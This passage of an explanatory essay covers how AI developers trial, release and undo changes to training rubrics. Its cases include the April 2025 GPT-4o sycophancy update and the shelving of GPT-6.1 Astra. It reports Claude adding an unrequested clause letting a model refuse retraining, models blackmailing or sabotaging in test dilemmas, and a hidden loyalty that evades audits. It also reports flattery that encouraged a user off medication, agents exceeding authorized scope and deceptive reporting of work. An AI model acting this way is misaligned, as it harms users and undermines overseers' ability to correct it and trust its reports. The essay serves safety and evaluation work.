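A second check is to remove the suspected cause and retrain. Kutasov and colleagues say that when Anthropic's researchers suspect one part of reinforcement learning is causing a problem, they run training with and without that part. For the rubric, the team could train a third group of policies with the new sentence but no worked examples. If the medical advice returns, the examples contributed to its loss.

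Sometimes the cause is a line that nobody requested. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to accept correction even in extreme cases, using documents written by Claude Opus 5.5. The model's rate of consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero however many documents it trained on, though the same method had worked for other unintuitive beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed Claude for a reason, it eventually admitted adding a clause that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent.

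This is one user's anecdote, and Claude's account of its own motives was a guess. Still, the experiment revealed the clause only because it tested the behavior the clause affected. A second person could have found the clause before any training by comparing the request with the draft.

People should also read the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied small models whose training data had made them secretly loyal to a politician. Auditors who questioned the models mostly missed this loyalty, but a monitor that read samples of the data could flag the examples that caused it.

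### How far training on principles carries over

The creature metaphors spread further than anyone wanted, but good behavior often doesn't spread far enough, and a model may show it only in situations similar to its training.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did something of this kind 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

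The team got a similar improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. The model did as well on the test dilemmas as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it scored better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

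Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way sometimes gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed, so they had not fully adopted the character in the document.

A reviewer could not have predicted some of these effects by reading the training text. The team tested an instruction that most reviewers would have rejected on sight, which told the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. Placing it before examples of good behavior during training reduced misbehavior more, apparently because the model learned to behave well in spite of it.

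By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging about alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The May results are compatible with this because they came from comparing many datasets and keeping the ones that worked best. An untested edit to a constitution is more likely to perform like an ordinary attempt than like the best of many.

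An edit can also change what a model learns from the same data. Li and colleagues wrote two documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses. One said the cheeses were affordable, and the other linked them to American values. The team trained one copy of a model on texts about each document, then gave both copies the same examples of cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transportation, while the second became more pro-American on economic and cultural questions.

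If Okafor had changed only the reasons in a constitution, someone who compared the fine-tuning examples before and after might have found no difference. A trial of such an edit also needs to include the later fine-tuning. In the cheese experiment, models that read the documents but did not train on the cheese examples showed a weaker effect on new subjects.

Li and colleagues also compared three documents with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehavior in a test that informed the model that the company might replace it. With only the five rules, one model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. That fell to 2% with the explanations and 12% with the extra rules. An editor who cuts explanations to shorten a constitution may therefore weaken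 its rules without changing their wording.

### Whether a small trial predicts a large run

The most encouraging evidence comes from the half-hour training runs. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. But a company's full-scale model may be hundreds of times larger than its trial policies. The agents were also looking for strong effects on known faults, while an accidental side effect of a rubric edit may be weaker and may not be measured at all.

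The amount of later training matters too. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With few examples, models first trained on documents about the intended behavior did much better than models that weren't. With many examples that included reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared for one of the two models, as both versions approached zero misbehavior. A small trial could therefore overstate the effect of an edit that later training would mostly override. In the goblin case, a small trial might have understated the effect, since the habit grew over several generations of models.

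Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. None of these experiments measured the side effects of each edit in a varied set using small trials and then checked the results against full-scale runs. So although small trials have predicted some intended improvements in larger models, these experiments don't show that small trials can predict the unintended effects of a rubric edit.

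A company can start collecting that evidence from its own work by saving the trial's prediction for each edit and later comparing it with the full-scale model's behavior. If the trials correctly predicted the direction of 18 out of 20 effects, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from 68% to 99%. That range is wide, but the company would know far more than it does after one success. Full-scale runs usually include many edits at once, so some comparisons will need another run without the edit being tested.

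Running the trial at several model sizes can also show whether an effect shrinks or grows with scale. Suppose the new brevity text reduces medical advice by eight points in a policy with 1 billion parameters, five in one with 4 billion, and two in one with 16 billion. Larger policies may be better at distinguishing a recap from a warning, so the problem may disappear at full scale. If the effect instead grows from two points to eight as the policies get larger, Okafor should rewrite the sentence before anyone uses it in a larger run.

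A harmful effect that appears with most seeds is a good reason to hold an edit back. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the edit is safe, because the trial may have been too small or used the wrong questions. Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic's staff keep checking during the large run, watching for both the improvement they expected and unexpected changes. For Okafor's edit, that would mean asking early checkpoints the same medical questions that the trial policies were asked, early enough that stopping the run would still save most of its cost.

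## Deciding on release and undoing a harmful change

A company rarely trains a full-scale model for just one edit. By the time Okafor's sentence about recaps has passed its trial, colleagues may have four other approved edits waiting, and the company will train its next model on all five. Each edit has passed its own tests, but nobody has yet tested them together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

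OpenAI once released a combination of this kind, with bad results. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training adjustments independently for these updates, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch.

The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting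 *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medications and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

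Changes can pass separately and fail together, as in this invented example. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer to that user 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.5 higher, and each takes 15% of the total weight from the main reward.

| New signals | Weight left on the main reward | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.30 |
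| One | 85% | 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Two | 70% | 0.70 × 0.3 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.06 |
| Three | 55% | 0.55 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.5 = −0.06 |

If a team tested the signals one at a time, the frank answer would win every test, but training with all three would push the model toward flattery. Each of the three signals reduces the frank answer's lead by the same amount, 0.12. A team that had recorded the size of the lead in each test, not just which answer won, could have predicted the reversal by subtraction.

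### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the updated model on its evaluation datasets covering math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

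The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had also trained the model partly to earn good ratings. A sycophantic model would therefore do well in both training and the test.

Some expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

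The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and, on Monday, April 28, started returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating behavior problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process.

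Under this rule, a company might never release anything, because experienced testers may feel uneasy about every new model. A tester's concern could instead delay the launch by a fixed period, perhaps a week, while someone turns it into a test. In April 2025, a test of a few dozen conversations in which users describe bad plans might have been enough. If the testers can't find anything specific within the week, the people responsible for the release can approve it and record why.

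### When behavior tests stopped a release

In a more recent case with a different outcome, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it reported its work to users.

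The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story on NPR. The improvement and the fault may have been hard to separate, since an agent that won't give up on a task has more reason to go beyond what its user allowed.

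*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each of Jain's concerns. A comparison with the last release is easy to explain and hard to dispute, but it can let a model get worse gradually. If a company tolerates a drop of one point per release because that is within the noise, five releases can lose five points without any of them failing. GPT-4o had that many updates in a year. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older model would reveal the decline.

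None of these reports gives the score the model needed, identifies the change in training that caused the problem, or connects the problem to a rubric. The case does show that OpenAI was willing to cancel a planned product because of how a model behaved, which it had not done 17 months earlier. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section headed "Blocker Deception".

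A company also has to settle who makes such decisions. Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI didn't name anyone in its account. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from different departments recommended safeguards for risks of severe harm, the company's leadership approved or rejected them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

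A similar division of roles would suit the release of a model trained on edited rubrics. The people who wrote the edits would present the evidence, and someone with no stake in the launch date would decide. Both sides should agree on the passing scores before anyone sees the results.

### Testing five edits with six runs

OpenAI said only that each change in the GPT-4o update "may have played a part". Measuring how much each change contributes requires training more versions of the model.

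If the team already has results for the old texts, testing every combination of the five edits waiting for release takes 31 training runs (2⁵ − 1). The team can instead train one small policy with all five edits and five more that each leave out a different edit, which takes six runs. With five random seeds for each version, that is 30 runs instead of 155.

Suppose the policy with all five edits flatters users, and the one without edit C doesn't. The harm then depends on C, though C may cause it only in combination with other edits. If three of the edits were the invented signals above, leaving out any one of them would rank the frank answer first again, so the company could drop whichever it valued least. But the frank answer would lead by only 0.06, so the next update might reverse the order again.

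The six runs can also reveal a fault in one edit that another edit is hiding. If A makes answers too short and B makes them longer, answers from the full bundle may look normal, but those from the version without B will be too short. The team then knows it can't remove B later without also fixing A.

These runs can miss several things:

- A and B may each be enough to cause the harm, so leaving out only one of them changes nothing. Five edits make ten pairs, and leaving out each pair in turn takes ten more runs.
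- The company may drop two edits after a late objection. None of the six runs tested the three that remain, so that combination needs a run of its own.
- If no evaluation measures sycophancy, all six versions can pass while all six flatter users.

Running only the judge takes much less compute than training. Judging 2,000 pairs of answers under all 31 combinations of edits would take 62,000 comparisons, and the results would help identify which pairs of edits to test in a training run. This works only for edits to the text that the judge reads. In GPT-4o's case, the changes to memory and training data might not have affected a judge's verdicts.

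### Releasing in stages

Even good trials miss some effects that users later discover, so many companies release a model to a few people first. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations at the start of September 2026, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Because of security concerns, the US government had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and get approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

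A staged release of the model trained on the five edits might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Who gets the model | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own staff | 1 week |
| 2 | 0.1% of users | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 5% of users | 2 weeks |
| 4 | Everyone | Monitoring continues |

The percentage of users included in each release stage should depend on how many people use the product. Georgetown Law cites OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. Starting the public release with 1% of them would have reached 5 million people, while starting with 0.1% would have reached 500,000.

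One person on duty should be able to pause the rollout, or return users to the old model, without asking anyone. Resuming the rollout should take two people, as with a paused training run. OpenAI finished its GPT-4o rollout on a Friday and recognized the problem on a Sunday, so someone with this authority has to be reachable on weekends. The team can also set the rollout to stop automatically, for example if the share of medical answers that say when to see a doctor drops by more than three percentage points.

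During each stage, the company should keep a random group of similar users on the old model for comparison, because the news or the school calendar can change what people ask. It should also track some measures that were not used in training. For Okafor's edit, these would include whether the model still gives the medical advice that the trial policies tended to drop. People should also read a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to have them read, since they may find problems that nobody thought to measure.

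Users can help if they know that something has changed. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early and give feedback. These volunteers may differ from ordinary users. For example, someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to sign up.

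How long each stage should last depends on how rare the effect is. Suppose one conversation in 20,000 involves a user who has stopped taking medication, and the new model encourages this in 5% of those conversations. The harmful reply occurs about once in 400,000 conversations. To have a 95% chance of at least one such reply, the company needs about three times that many conversations, or 1.2 million. If the stage handles 100,000 conversations a day, that takes 12 days. If the monitoring software detects only 30% of these replies, the company needs 40 days to have the same chance of detecting one.

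Searching for conversations about medication would reduce the number someone has to check from 1.2 million to about 60, but it wouldn't shorten the wait, because users would still have to start those 60 conversations. Simulated users could have 60 such conversations in an afternoon, before the release begins. A company should therefore use simulations for the rare situations it can imagine and rely on the waiting period for the others.

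Testing a change on more users doesn't reveal effects that take time to develop. Even with a million users, a two-day test can't show how the model affects people in their third week of using it. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, which Georgetown Law quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

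### Undoing the edit

Suppose monitoring shows that the rubric line "where the uncertainty is serious" has taught a model to leave out warnings. The company first restores the old rubric and stops every training or labeling job that uses the new one. It also cancels the signed approval for the faulty prompt so no job can load it again. Otherwise an old template or backup could bring the line back, much as a code update revived old instructions for Grok.

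The next step is to find everything the line helped produce, including labels, preference models, generated rubrics and checkpoints. The invented training records for runs 41 to 44 make this a short search:

| Checkpoint | How the line reached it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| C41 | It didn't | Give this model to users for now |
| C42 | Label set D8 | Correct D8 and retrain from Base-7 |
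| C43 | Label set D8 | Retrain from Base-7 on corrected D8 and on D9 |
| C44 | Its starting model, C42 | Retrain from the new C42 on D9 |

The order matters because C44 depends on C42. If the company no longer needs C43, it can delete that model and save the cost of a run.

Correcting D8 means rerunning the same version of the judge under the old rubric and replacing the labels. Just deleting the labels that the line flipped would leave the model with less evidence about when to mention uncertainty than it had before the edit, because those labels come from the comparisons in which uncertainty made a difference.

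A run that uses the judge's score directly as a reward may have no labels to correct. If the rubric changed at step 6,000 of 10,000, the company can go back to the last checkpoint before that step and repeat about 4,000 steps. This works only if the company saved checkpoints regularly and recorded when the rubric changed.

Returning users to C41 is much faster than retraining, but it also removes every improvement made since then and brings back C41's faults. OpenAI's rollback removed what the April update had added, but not any sycophancy that GPT-4o already had. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. A company should practice rolling back before it needs to, because an older model may not work with newer tools. OpenAI took a day to complete its rollback, partly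 to avoid introducing new problems.

If the harm is too small to justify the cost of retraining, the company can instead train the affected model further on corrected labels. This may hide the habit rather than remove it, so the corrected model needs the same tests as a new edit. The tests should include questions unlike those in the corrective training.

Text written by the affected models is harder to clean up. It can carry a habit into later training, as it did with the goblins, and if the fault is a missing warning, engineers have no word to search for. The only dependable method is to store the name of the checkpoint with every answer it writes, then remove all the answers from C42, C43 and C44. A classifier that finds 90% of 10,000 faulty examples would leave 1,000 in the data.

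If users gave a flattering model a thumbs-up before it was withdrawn, and the company later trains on those ratings, it will be teaching the next model to flatter. ChatGPT can also keep memories of its users, and OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. A restored model that reads a memory or an old conversation from the faulty period might continue in the same tone. The company can set aside the ratings and delete or regenerate the memories, but it can't take back answers that people have copied onto websites, where a later model may read them.

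Undoing a harmful change also does not reach people who have already received bad advice. If a faulty rubric had led a model to omit drug warnings, correcting the model would do nothing for someone still following its earlier answer. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed users that some of their exchanges had raised safety concerns.

### Why a corrective prompt is only a stopgap

OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. A prompt change can take effect within minutes, so it's a sensible emergency measure. Part of the problem may have started in the prompt, and a new prompt can fully correct that kind of fault. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

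An instruction in the prompt can't correct what the model learned in training. "Do not flatter the user" works only where it is present, and businesses that build products on the model may write their own prompts. Engineers who use the model to write training examples may also leave the instruction out. Even where it is present, it may not override the trained habit, as Khursheed and colleagues found when they put a constitution back into their models' instructions.

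A corrective line in the prompt can also make the problem look solved, because scores may return to normal when evaluations include the line, even though the model still has the habit. Testers should therefore measure the model both with and without the line, which should have an expiry date and a named person responsible for replacing the model. Even in an emergency, the line needs a second person's approval because new wording can have side effects, such as "Do not flatter the user" making a model curt with someone who is grieving.

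### The review after an incident

Before anyone deletes the faulty model, the company should lock away a copy, together with its prompts, labels and logs, and mark it as barred from release. Engineers can't run ablations on a model that no longer exists. Someone outside the teams that approved the change should then write a timeline and ask of each control why it didn't prevent the harm. The answers call for different repairs:

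| What happened to the control | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't exist | OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy | Build one |
| Someone bypassed it | The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 | Make the system refuse unapproved text |
| It worked but couldn't detect the effect | OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the model | Change what it measures |
| It gave a warning, and the company went ahead | OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off | Require a follow-up test before anyone overrules a warning |

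A company that confuses a change that reviewers wrongly approved with one that bypassed review will choose the wrong fix. Adding a third approver to the GPT-4o launch would probably have changed little, because that person would have seen the same encouraging numbers. A larger A/B test would have given stronger evidence that users liked being flattered. Rewriting xAI's guidelines for reviewers would not have stopped the person who bypassed review in May 2025.

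The reviewers can check their diagnosis by running each existing control again on the saved change. If a control now catches the fault, they should find out what was different at the time. They should also try any new test on old models. A useful sycophancy test would fail the April 2025 version of GPT-4o and pass an older model that users found acceptable. If it fails both, it will hold up every release, and people will soon ignore it.

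OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face's servers. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorized target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Within the month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorized scope.

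A perfect score on a test modeled on one incident may mean only that a model handles that kind of incident well. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The reviewers should therefore write several variations on the incident and withhold some from the people who train the next model. For the medication case, one variation could involve a user who plans to stop taking insulin, and another a user who wants to quit a job because of a dream.
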